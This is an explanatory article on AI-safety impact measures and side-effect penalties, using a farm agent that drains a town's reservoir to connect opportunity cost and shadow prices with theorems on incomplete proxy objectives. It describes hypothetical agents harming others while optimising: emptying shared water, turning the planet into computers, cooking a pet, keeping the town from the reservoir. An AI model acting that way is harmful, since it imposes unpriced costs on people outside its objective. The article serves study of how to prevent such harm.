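# How impact measures and side-effect penalties handle costs outside the stated objective

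## What are unlisted resources, opportunity costs and impact penalties?

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what can still happen in it. An agent is any program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as one that moves a robot or runs a farm. AI safety researchers devised these measures for agents whose instructions are incomplete. The designer multiplies the measure by a weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward, hoping that the agent will then avoid disturbing things the instructions don't mention. Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

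The usual examples in this literature involve things breaking. Using up a resource raises a related problem, which economists had terms for long before machine learning.

### A farm, a town and a reservoir

Suppose a farm owner puts a software agent in charge of the farm and tells it to grow the largest crop it can this season without spending more than a fixed sum. An unmetered pipe connects the farm to a reservoir that also supplies a town's drinking water. The agent's instructions don't mention water.

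The objective is crop yield, which the owner tells the agent to maximise. The constraint set, meaning the limits that the agent must respect while maximising, contains only the money budget. The water is an unlisted resource because it has other uses and neither the objective nor the constraint set mentions it. The owner did not name seed or diesel either, but the agent has to buy those, so the budget limits their use. The water is free, so the budget does not limit how much of it the agent uses.

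The agent may have an excellent model of the reservoir, because irrigation raises yield. But its objective assigns no value to water left in the reservoir, so pumping another litre is worthwhile as long as it increases the yield at all.

The opportunity cost of the pumping is what it gives up. Henderson, the editor of an encyclopedia of economics, defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-best use. In his example, a student pays $4,000 a year in tuition at a state college, the government adds $8,000, and the student gives up a job that would have paid $20,000. The year therefore costs $32,000, of which $20,000 appears on no invoice. Counted this way, a cost is a difference between two courses of events, so Henderson leaves out room and board, which the student would need in either case.

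The opportunity cost of using a litre of water on the wheat field is the value that litre would have had in its best other use. Only the best one counts, since the litre could not have gone to two places. Water usually has competing uses. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2025) describes it as sustaining farming, human communities and the natural environment. The opportunity cost changes with the season, because the litre might have been drinking water in a dry August but might have had no other use after a wet winter, with the reservoir spilling over the dam.

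An opportunity cost can fall on the decision-maker or on someone else. The farm bears the loss if the best other use was a late planting on the same farm, but if it was the town's, the loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, notes that most externalities change what other people can consume or produce in ways that prices do not fully capture. The town's loss is of this kind, because the town lost an opportunity and no price the farm faced reflected that.

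A side effect is a change in the world that is not part of the objective, such as the lower waterline. An opportunity cost is forgone value, and it can be large when the side effect is slight, or the reverse. If the agent empties half the reservoir, nothing breaks and the autumn rain will refill it, but the town goes short of water all summer. If a tractor under the agent's control crushes a cracked vase that someone had put out with the rubbish, that side effect is irreversible, but the opportunity cost is nil because nobody had another use for the vase. The size of the change is also a poor guide to the opportunity cost, because a one-metre fall in the waterline is the same physical change in a wet spring as in a drought, but the lost water matters more in a drought.

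So a side-effect penalty counts opportunity costs only to the extent that its measure of change happens to track lost uses. A penalty that measured damage would be zero in the reservoir example.

### The side-effects problem in machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists negative side effects as one of five research problems about accidents with learning systems. It credits a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong on reduced impact as an earlier, informal treatment. Its example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water is in its way, and the robot will probably knock it over because only the box affects the reward. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every disruption in advance.

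An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about all the others, and an agent that optimises it might cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. In the reservoir example, using the last thousand litres may add only a few grains of wheat. Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers should write something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible."

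They had two reasons for wanting a general solution and not a patch for each task. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job, so a method that works for one robot might carry over to another. Side effects are also likely to be bad on average, because the present state of things may already reflect what people want, and a disturbance tends to move away from it. I would expect the second reason to

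 carry less weight for a shared resource. The reservoir's level in May reflects the winter's rain as much as anyone's wishes, and the town does not want the water to stay at that level. It wants to be able to draw the water down itself.

Most later work took up their proposal of an impact regulariser, a term that penalises change to the environment. This term could make the agent prefer less disruptive ways of doing its job, or it could limit the agent to a "budget" of impact. On the farm, the agent would then have an impact budget as well as a money budget. The impact budget would limit water use even though nobody had listed water as a constraint, provided that the measure counts a falling reservoir as impact. Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* gave the budget a unit, roughly the impact of making one paperclip, and limited the agent to a fixed number of units.

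Amodei and colleagues made four other suggestions:

- Learn the regulariser from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid the furniture.
- Penalise influence as well as effects. A cleaning robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. The best-known measure of influence, empowerment, handles this badly: a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit of control.
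- Model the other agents in the environment, people included, and avoid harming their interests.
- Leave the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

The suggestion about other agents comes closest to the town's complaint. Amodei and colleagues remarked that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for the real aim, which is to avoid negative externalities. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent has no need to avoid it. In 2016 they thought that practical systems with a rich enough model of other people were still a long way off. An impact penalty is attractive because it needs no account of who the townspeople are or what they want, but that is also a reason to doubt that it will protect them.

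### States, rewards and Q-values

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic terms used in formulas for impact penalties. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which on the farm would include the waterline, the soil moisture and the money left. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as opening the pump for an hour, and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number that expresses the objective. One action, the no-op, means doing nothing for a step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

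The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward. A reward $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a default of 0.996, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 67% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would keep almost none. A farm agent with a low discount factor would have little reason to save water even for its own next planting.

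A Q-value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible next states. The formula defines each Q-value in terms of the next ones, so an agent can learn them by trial. It starts with guesses. After each step, it adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the best next action, then moves its guess for the action it took part of the way towards that sum.

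A Q-value belongs to a reward function, and the reward function need not be the one the agent is pursuing. Take a second reward, $R_{\text{town}}$, that pays one point for each day on which the town's tanks are full. The difference

$$Q_{\text{town}}(s, \text{pump}) - Q_{\text{town}}(s, \text{no-op})$$

is then the change in what the agent could still achieve for the tanks if it pumps now instead of doing nothing for one step. When the difference is negative, it puts a number on a lost opportunity. A goal that the agent is not pursuing, and that serves only for measurements like this one, is an auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues introduce the idea with everyday cases: time spent reading their paper is time not spent learning woodworking, and a person who goes hiking cannot reach the airport as quickly.

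An owner who thought to write down $R_{\text{town}}$ could have mentioned the town in the instructions. Impact measures therefore have to use goals or states that the designer picks without knowing which of them matter.

### The general form of an impact penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a formula that covers most of the proposals. In slightly simplified notation:

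$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified. The baseline $b_t$ is the state against which the agent's effects are measured. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of measured impact.

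Krakovna and colleagues use two tasks to explain why they subtract a penalty instead of imposing a ban. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both involve irreversible damage, and a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however high its reward. A penalty can separate the two cases. Suppose that walking round the vase reduces the reward by 0.1, that the omelette earns a reward of 1, and that the deviation measure is 1 for breaking either the vase or the eggs. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty in each case is 0.5, so the agent walks round the vase but breaks the eggs. By the same arithmetic, the farm agent would drain the reservoir if the reward for the extra wheat outweighed the penalty.

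The formula leaves three choices to the designer, and each affects how the formula treats the water. One is the baseline, which could be the waterline on the day of planting, the waterline as it would be now if the agent had never acted, or the waterline after a single no-op. The choice of baseline changes the agent's incentives.

The deviation measure determines what counts as change. Lindner and colleagues illustrate its importance with a chemical plant whose agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions release harmless waste such as oxygen and others release poison, but the penalty treats a kilogram of either alike. The agent may then choose a reaction that releases little waste, most of it toxic. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, since a high weight shuts the plant and a lower one leaves the risk of poison. A penalty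 on litres pumped would have the same defect, because it would penalize a litre about to spill over the dam as much as a litre from the town's last week of supply, though only the second has a large opportunity cost. Measures that count lost options instead of litres or kilograms are meant to address this defect.

Finally, the weight has to convert between units, in this case from metres of waterline to tonnes of wheat. It also has to be large enough to affect decisions, but not so large that the farm stops operating.

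Researchers still build on this form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a side-effect penalty that averages the losses in several Q-values when the agent acts instead of doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's utility as its outcome minus a weight times its harm rate, relative to a reference action, and its examples include surgery for early-stage patients. This penalty measures harm rather than change in the world. A harm rate for the surgical patients would not, by itself, account for someone else's need for the operating theatre.

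## Why does an optimiser treat an unlisted resource as free?

Without an impact penalty, the farm agent's objective and constraints alone determine how much each resource is worth to the agent. Economists call this value a shadow price, meaning how much the objective would improve if a constraint were loosened by one unit. *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011) illustrates this with a firm that makes two products on one production line and has a fixed number of machine hours. The shadow price of an hour is the most the manager would pay to run the line for one more hour, which is $40 if that hour would bring in $40 of profit.

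*Shadow Prices*, an encyclopedia article, defines a shadow price as a resource's value to the decision maker, and notes that it often, but not always, equals the market price. On the farm, the agent is the decision maker, so the shadow price of water depends on how the water affects the wheat.

To find a shadow price, a mathematician replaces the limit on a resource with a charge for using it. At a price of zero the firm would want more hours than it has, and at a very high price it would shut the line. At some price in between, the firm has no reason to want more hours than it has. This price is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and at the optimum it equals the shadow price. *Duality*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Iancu, 2024), introduces multipliers the same way, as prices or penalties that replace constraints.

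### The reservoir in numbers

In an invented example, $w$ units of water give a wheat yield of $10w - w^2/2$. The first unit adds 9.5 to the yield and the tenth adds only 0.5. Beyond ten units, the field is waterlogged and the yield falls. The reservoir holds 12 units, and each unit left in it is worth 6 to the town, measured on the same scale as the wheat.

The agent pumps 10 units because that gives the highest yield. The farm gets 50 and the two remaining units are worth 12 to the town, for a total of 62. The total would be highest if the agent pumped 4 units, the point at which a little more water would add 6 per unit to the yield, the same amount the town would lose. The farm would then get 32 in wheat and the town 48, for a total of 80. If the agent had done nothing, the total would have been 72, so its pumping leaves the farm and the town together 10 worse off.

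The loss comes from the fifth to the tenth units. Together they add 18 to the wheat and take 36 from the town.

Now suppose the owner states a limit of $L$ units. Water is then no longer an unlisted resource, and the agent's problem has a Lagrangian, which is the objective minus a charge for exceeding the limit. With $\mu$ for the multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,\mu) = 10w - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - \mu\,(w - L)$$

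Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list the conditions that an optimum has to meet, written for minimisation problems. For the farm they come to this:

- The agent stays within the limit, so $w \le L$.
- The multiplier is not negative, so $\mu \ge 0$.
- A small change in $w$ no longer improves the Lagrangian, so $10 - w - \mu = 0$.
- Either the limit binds or the multiplier is zero, so $\mu\,(w - L) = 0$.

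The last condition is called complementary slackness. A limit binds when the agent uses everything the limit allows. If the agent uses less, the limit has slack, and the agent would gain nothing from loosening it, so the limit's shadow price is zero.

With a limit of 12, the agent still uses the 10 units it would use without one, so $\mu = 0$. If the limit is 4, a multiplier of zero would again lead to 10 units and break the limit. The limit must therefore bind, so $w = 4$ and $\mu = 10 - 4 = 6$.

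| Case | Water used | Wheat | Value to the town | Total | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 | – |
| Agent, no stated limit | 10 | 50 | 12 | 62 | none |
| Agent, limit of 12 | 10 | 50 | 12 | 62 | 0 |
| Agent, limit of 4 | 4 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 6 |

A shadow price is a rate for small changes. Here the rate is 6, but raising the limit from 4 to 5 would add only 5.5 to the yield, because each further bit of water does less for the wheat. Boyd and Vandenberghe's slides show that when the multiplier method solves the original problem exactly, the gain per unit of loosening the limit is at most the multiplier.

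With a limit of 4, the shadow price equals the town's value for water only because 4 is the best level of use, and whoever chose that limit had to know what the water was worth to the town. With a limit of 7, the shadow price would have been 3. If a drought raised the town's value to 9 per unit, the best use would fall to 1 unit, but the shadow price of the 4-unit limit would still be 6. Nothing about the town enters the farm's Lagrangian, so the person who set the limit can't learn the town's value from the multiplier.

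An optimiser treats an unlisted resource as free because, without a stated limit, there is no constraint and so no multiplier to give the resource a shadow price. When the owner states no limit on water, the agent behaves as it does under the limit of 12, which is inactive. Iancu notes that removing an inactive constraint from a linear problem doesn't change the optimum, and the same holds here because the yield curve has a single peak.

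### Constrained Markov decision processes

The states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning make up what researchers call a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running total. As *SHAPO* (2026) defines it, each action has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward $J_r(\pi)$ among those whose expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$ is at most a threshold $\beta$. The farm's cost could be the litres pumped in each step. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise

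$$J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \beta\big)$$

and adjust $\mu$ until the policy respects the threshold. An impact penalty looks much the same, except that the designer picks its weight directly instead of deriving it from a limit.

Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that describing a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair turns the constrained problem into a linear program. The optimal multiplier is then the shadow price of the constraint, as in ordinary resource allocation, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

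Rawat's simulated factory shows the effect of adding a carbon budget as a constraint. The factory can run on dirty energy, which costs 2 per unit of output and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, or on clean energy, which costs 5 and emits half a ton. An agent that learned from profit alone earned about 258 and emitted about 99 tons, both discounted over time. Its emissions exceeded the carbon budget of about 31, which was not part of its problem. With the budget included, an exact solution gives a profit of 186 and a shadow price of 1.20 per ton. Moving one unit of output from dirty to clean energy costs an extra 3 and saves 2.5 tons, which gives the same price, since 3 divided by 2.5 is 1.20.

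A learning agent doesn't have this exact solution, so it must find the multiplier by trial. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual rule, which raises the multiplier while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it otherwise. In Rawat's factory, the multiplier rose from zero and settled at about 1.40, somewhat too high. The agent then emitted about 28 tons, below its budget, and earned about 178.

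The same rule works on the reservoir. Suppose the limit is 4 and each update raises the multiplier by half of the excess use. At a multiplier of 0, the agent pumps 10 units, which is 6 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 3. The agent then pumps 7 units, and the multiplier rises to 4.5, then 5.25, and keeps approaching 6. If the limit is 12, the agent is 2 units under it at a multiplier of 0. The rule would lower the multiplier, but the multiplier can't be negative, so it stays at zero. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) calls a multiplier of zero the trivial case, in which the constraint is not active.

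The agent in *CLAUSE* (2025) answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It has separate budgets for links, time and tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Each budget has a multiplier that measures how much accuracy one more unit of the resource would add, and raising the multiplier penalises use of that resource more heavily. If other users needed the same database server, the load on it would have no multiplier until a designer added a fourth budget. More training would not change that, because the rule only adjusts multipliers for resources that already have a budget.

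### Russell's remark on extreme values

A well-known statement of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further than the reservoir example. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion at Edge.org, he wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted.

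In the reservoir example, the objective omits the water left for the town, whose extreme value would be zero. The agent stops at 10 of the 12 units because more water would harm the wheat. This leaves 2 units for the town, so the remark does not hold with these numbers.

Russell's remark would hold if the numbers were a little different. If every unit of water added 10 to the yield, the agent would pump all 12. Linear problems typically work this way, since a linear program that has a solution normally has one at a corner of the set of allowed choices. The agent would also empty the reservoir if the reservoir held only 8 units and the yield curve stayed the same. Water would then have a shadow price of 2 for the farm, because an extra unit would still help the wheat, but the calculation would still leave out the town's 6. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, quotes the remark as the intuition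 behind a theorem on incomplete objectives, which assumes that the agent's proxy keeps rising with every feature it includes. The farm's yield doesn't meet that assumption because it peaks at 10 units.

Russell wrote "often", so a single counterexample doesn't refute him. An agent reaches the extreme only if the resource runs out before the agent's use for it does. The variable must also be linked to the objective. The colour of the pump house has no effect on wheat, so the agent has no reason to repaint it.

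Pushing a variable to its extreme is also neither necessary nor sufficient for net harm. The reservoir agent does more harm than good with 2 units still in the reservoir. The reverse happens in one of Neth's examples, where the true value of an outcome is happiness plus beauty but the agent maximises happiness alone. From a start of 2 and 2, it drives beauty to its lowest possible value of 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25. The total rises from 4 to about 4.25 because beauty could not fall any further. I'd therefore emphasise the second half of Russell's warning, because what matters is how much people lose when the variable moves, and they can lose a lot well before it reaches its limit.

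### When the agent leaves the water alone

An agent leaves an unlisted resource alone when it has no use for it, which is why the last two units stay in the reservoir. If the electricity for pumping came out of the money budget, the agent would pump somewhat less than 10 units, because the same money could buy seed. The town would benefit, but only by luck, since the amount of water saved would depend on the price of electricity and would be the same if the town didn't exist.

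This protection weakens as an agent gets better at finding uses for things. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells Marvin Minsky's thought experiment in which an agent has to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole planet into computing resources to improve its chances. An agent that capable has a use for nearly everything, even when its goal seems to need very little.

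An agent may also save a resource because it needs it later for its own objective. Suppose the 12 units have to last for two plantings with the same yield curve and no rain in between. Using 10 units and then 2 would yield 50 and 18, or 68 in total, while using 6 each time would yield 42 twice, or 84. An agent that values both harvests equally therefore leaves 6 units in the reservoir after the first planting. It counts this opportunity cost correctly because its objective includes the second harvest. To an observer, this would look like conservation. But the second planting empties the reservoir and leaves no water for the town, whereas an agent planning for a single season would have left 2 units.

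Finally, the agent pumps less if its reward is reduced by a charge for each unit that reflects the water's other uses. At a charge of 6 per unit, the agent pumps until another unit would add only 6 to the yield, which happens at 4 units. At a charge of 2, it would pump 8 units. Market prices could serve as this charge where a market for the water exists and the town's needs affect the price.

### Indifference and hostility

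The agent doesn't need to be hostile to the town to harm it. An indifferent agent stops at 10 units, because pumping the last two would lower the yield from 50 to 48. A hostile agent would pump them anyway, because it would value the town's loss for its own sake. Turner makes the same point about Minsky's example, where the agent has no "ill will" and is only searching for the plan that scores best on its formal objective.

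Indifference can still produce conflict. In the two-planting case, any water the town drew after the first harvest would reduce the second, so the agent would have a reason to keep the town away from the reservoir. Indifference can also cause serious damage without conflict. The Future of Life Institute imagines a household robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and cooks the family's cat. The robot has no measure of what the cat is worth to the family beyond its nutritional value.

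It takes a smaller penalty to change an indifferent agent's behaviour than a hostile one's. A penalty of 1 per unit would make the indifferent farm agent stop at 9 units instead of 10. The farm would lose half a unit of yield and the town would gain 6. If the agent were hostile, the same penalty would first have to outweigh whatever the agent gained from the town's thirst.

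## When does optimising an incomplete objective make people worse off?

In the reservoir example, the agent's pumping left the farm and the town a combined 10 worse off, but that result depended on the numbers chosen. If each unit of water is worth $v$ to the town, pumping ten units adds 50 to the value of the wheat while the town loses $10v$, so the two together are worse off only if $v$ is greater than 5. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which an agent with an incomplete objective is certain to do harm.

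### Attributes, a proxy and a shared limit

In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and a state is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute. People's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. This constraint is a physical limit, such as the amount of water in a valley, and the designer doesn't have to state it. Each attribute $i$ also has a lower bound $b_i$.

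The agent's objective is a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and increases with each of them. It omits the rest, such as the town's water supply in the farm example. The agent moves gradually from its starting state through other possible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. These are the only assumptions about the route, so the results don't depend on the agent's algorithm.

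Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a platform that ranks posts for its users. The designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility $U$ is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes they included in the proxy.

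Invented starting values show how this happens:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility peaks midway. To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as its marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost:

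$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The sensitivity of attribute $i$ is how much utility people gain when a little more of the shared resource goes to it. On the platform, it equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, it is 0.5 for ad revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so shifting attention from well-being to ad revenue makes people better off. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, which is the shadow price of the shared limit, and no small shift would help. After that, each further shift loses more utility from well-being than it gains from ad revenue, but the agent continues because the proxy still rises.

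### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 says that if the agent's path settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the final state leaves some unmentioned attribute $k$ above its lower bound.
2. Lower $k$ slightly. The proxy doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on $k$.
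3. $C$ rises with every attribute, so lowering $k$ frees some of the shared resource.
4. Use the freed resource to raise an attribute $j$ that the proxy does include. $C$ is continuous, so a small enough increase is possible.
5. The proxy rises with $j$, so the new state scores higher than the final state. The agent therefore had not reached the proxy's maximum, which contradicts the assumption that it had.

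Steps 3 and 4 move a resource from one use to another, and they need the transfer to work every time. On the farm it doesn't, because the yield peaks at 10 units. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made the general point in a review published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the reviewer's paraphrase, if moving in one direction always makes room for gains elsewhere, an optimal agent will move as far as it can in that direction. The reviewer thought that the argument relied heavily on the assumption of strict increase in every attribute, and that a hasty reader might miss this.

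Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state may even be optimal. If people care very little about an attribute, they may lose almost nothing when it reaches its lower bound.

### Theorem 2 and compactness

Theorem 2, which is about harm, requires that for any level of utility $u$, however low, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and give people at least $u$ is compact. In ordinary space, a compact set contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or leaves people with less utility than $u$.

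According to the theorem, compactness holds for every $u$ if and only if, for every proxy that omits at least one attribute and every level $u$, the agent eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below when an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound.

If the set of states that give people at least $u$ is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy value. From that state, the agent can lower an unmentioned attribute and use what this frees to raise a mentioned one, as in Theorem 1, provided the unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. The proxy is then higher than in any state that gives people at least $u$, so utility must be below $u$. An agent that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass this maximum. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact, a designer could choose an incomplete proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as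 far as possible while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

They also give a sufficient condition for compactness based on sensitivity. Each attribute's sensitivity must never increase as the attribute grows, and must eventually approach zero. $U$ and $C$ must be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the marginal resource cost of each attribute must stay above some positive number. The first requirement is a form of diminishing returns, which is plausible for water or attention. The same reviewer called the requirement of separate terms "an incredibly strong assumption", since it means the value of one attribute never depends on the level of another. For the town, clean water and a working pipe would each have to keep their full value without the other.

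Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how much depends on the lower bound. Call happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, the agent maximises $x$ alone, and a state is possible only if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra point of happiness uses up twice as much of the shared limit as the point before. Compactness holds here. The table shows where the agent ends up for different lower bounds on beauty, of which Neth uses only the first:

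| Lower bound on beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −0.3 | 4.26 | 3.96 |
| −3 | 4.31 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness barely changes from row to row. As the bound falls, the agent gives up more beauty for tiny gains in happiness, and utility can fall without limit. The platform example can't show harm on this scale because a sum of squares grows again when an attribute goes below zero. Pushing well-being far below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it.

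### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness alone does not guarantee that people end up worse off, because the theorem applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. In the example of happiness and beauty, compactness holds, but an agent that starts from $(2, 2)$ leaves people slightly better off when the lower bound is 0. They would have been worse off with a bound of −0.3.

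The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose utility can never fall below some number, and set $u$ at that number. Every state then gives people at least $u$, so the set in the theorem contains everything that $C$ allows. That set extends downwards forever, because $C$ falls whenever an attribute falls and the definition of compactness ignores the lower bounds. But an incomplete objective can surely do harm even when utility has a lower limit. Neth passes $x + y$ through an S-shaped function that maps all values into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking of states and the agent's behaviour stay the same, but compactness now fails.

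Compactness can also fail when the proxy does no harm. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. The agent moves everything from $x$ to $y$, which people value twice as much per unit, so the proxy and utility reach their maximum together.

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that every possible state with the highest true utility leaves at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the agent drives all the unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds, so it doesn't reach the best state if Minimal Balance holds. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A fair bargain would also give something to the unrepresented parties, such as the town in the reservoir example.

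An agent that misses the best state may still leave people better off than before. The Actual Balance condition covers losses relative to the starting state. It requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every possible state with this attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the agent then ends up leaving people worse off than they started.

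The two-attribute example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at $x = y \approx 3.32$, with a total of about 6.64. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting state. At $(3, 3)$ the total is 6, and no state with zero beauty has a total above 4.25, so the condition holds and the agent does harm. At $(2, 2)$ the total is only 4, so the condition fails.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, about 2.39 here. Actual proxy loss is the starting utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from $(3, 3)$ and −0.25 from $(2, 2)$. Discovering and using people's true utility function is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal proxy loss. On the farm, with water worth 6 per unit to the town, the ideal loss is 18 and the actual loss is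 10.

Actual Balance is more useful than compactness for judging a real case, because it compares the agent with doing nothing and needs only a ranking of states, whereas compactness depends on the numbers assigned to them. Checking Actual Balance for the reservoir would mean asking whether any harvest could make up for a town with no water. Neth supports the condition by suggesting that the present state of the world is at least somewhat balanced and exists for some reason. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average for a similar reason. This reasoning is less convincing where the present state is poor, like the start at $(2, 2)$.

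Because both conditions rely on Theorem 1, they describe only where the agent ends up. Neth points out that without further assumptions about the path, they don't determine how soon the harm comes. If someone switches the agent off midway, it may have done only good, as in the platform example.

### Objectives that mention everything at the wrong rate

When a proxy leaves something out, a designer might respond by listing every attribute anyone can think of, and so add the town's water to the farm's objective. The objective would then need to specify how much wheat a unit of the town's water is worth.

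Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade those attributes off differently than people do. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. For some such objectives, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up customer satisfaction entirely.

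Their theorem concerns the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If people value at least one such state at some level $\eta$ or less, then there is a proxy that includes every attribute and still leads a strong enough optimiser to a state they value at $\eta$ or less. The converse also holds. In Neth's example, the proxy $19x + y$ includes beauty, but it has the same maximum point as $x$ alone, where beauty is zero. The proxy $9x + y$, which gives beauty more relative weight, ends at about $(4.17, 1)$, for a total of 5.17. This is still worse than the total of 6 at a starting point of $(3, 3)$.

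The reservoir example shows roughly how large an error in the objective can be before people are worse off. If the objective assigns a value of 2 to each unit left for the town when the true value is 6, the agent pumps 8 units. The wheat is then worth 48 and the remaining water 24, so the total is 72, the same as with no agent. People lose overall if the assigned value is below 2 and gain if it is between 2 and 6. Even a rough estimate of the water's value, off by half, therefore helps a lot here.

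Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist but, as they acknowledge, they don't show how likely training is to produce one. An objective that includes every attribute has one guaranteed advantage over an incomplete one, because the agent won't give up an attribute without gaining something else that people value.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

The results so far treat utility as a function of a list of attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does not use such a list and asks how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. It considers fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them, which it calls consequentialist. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

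They define catastrophe by comparison with two reference levels:

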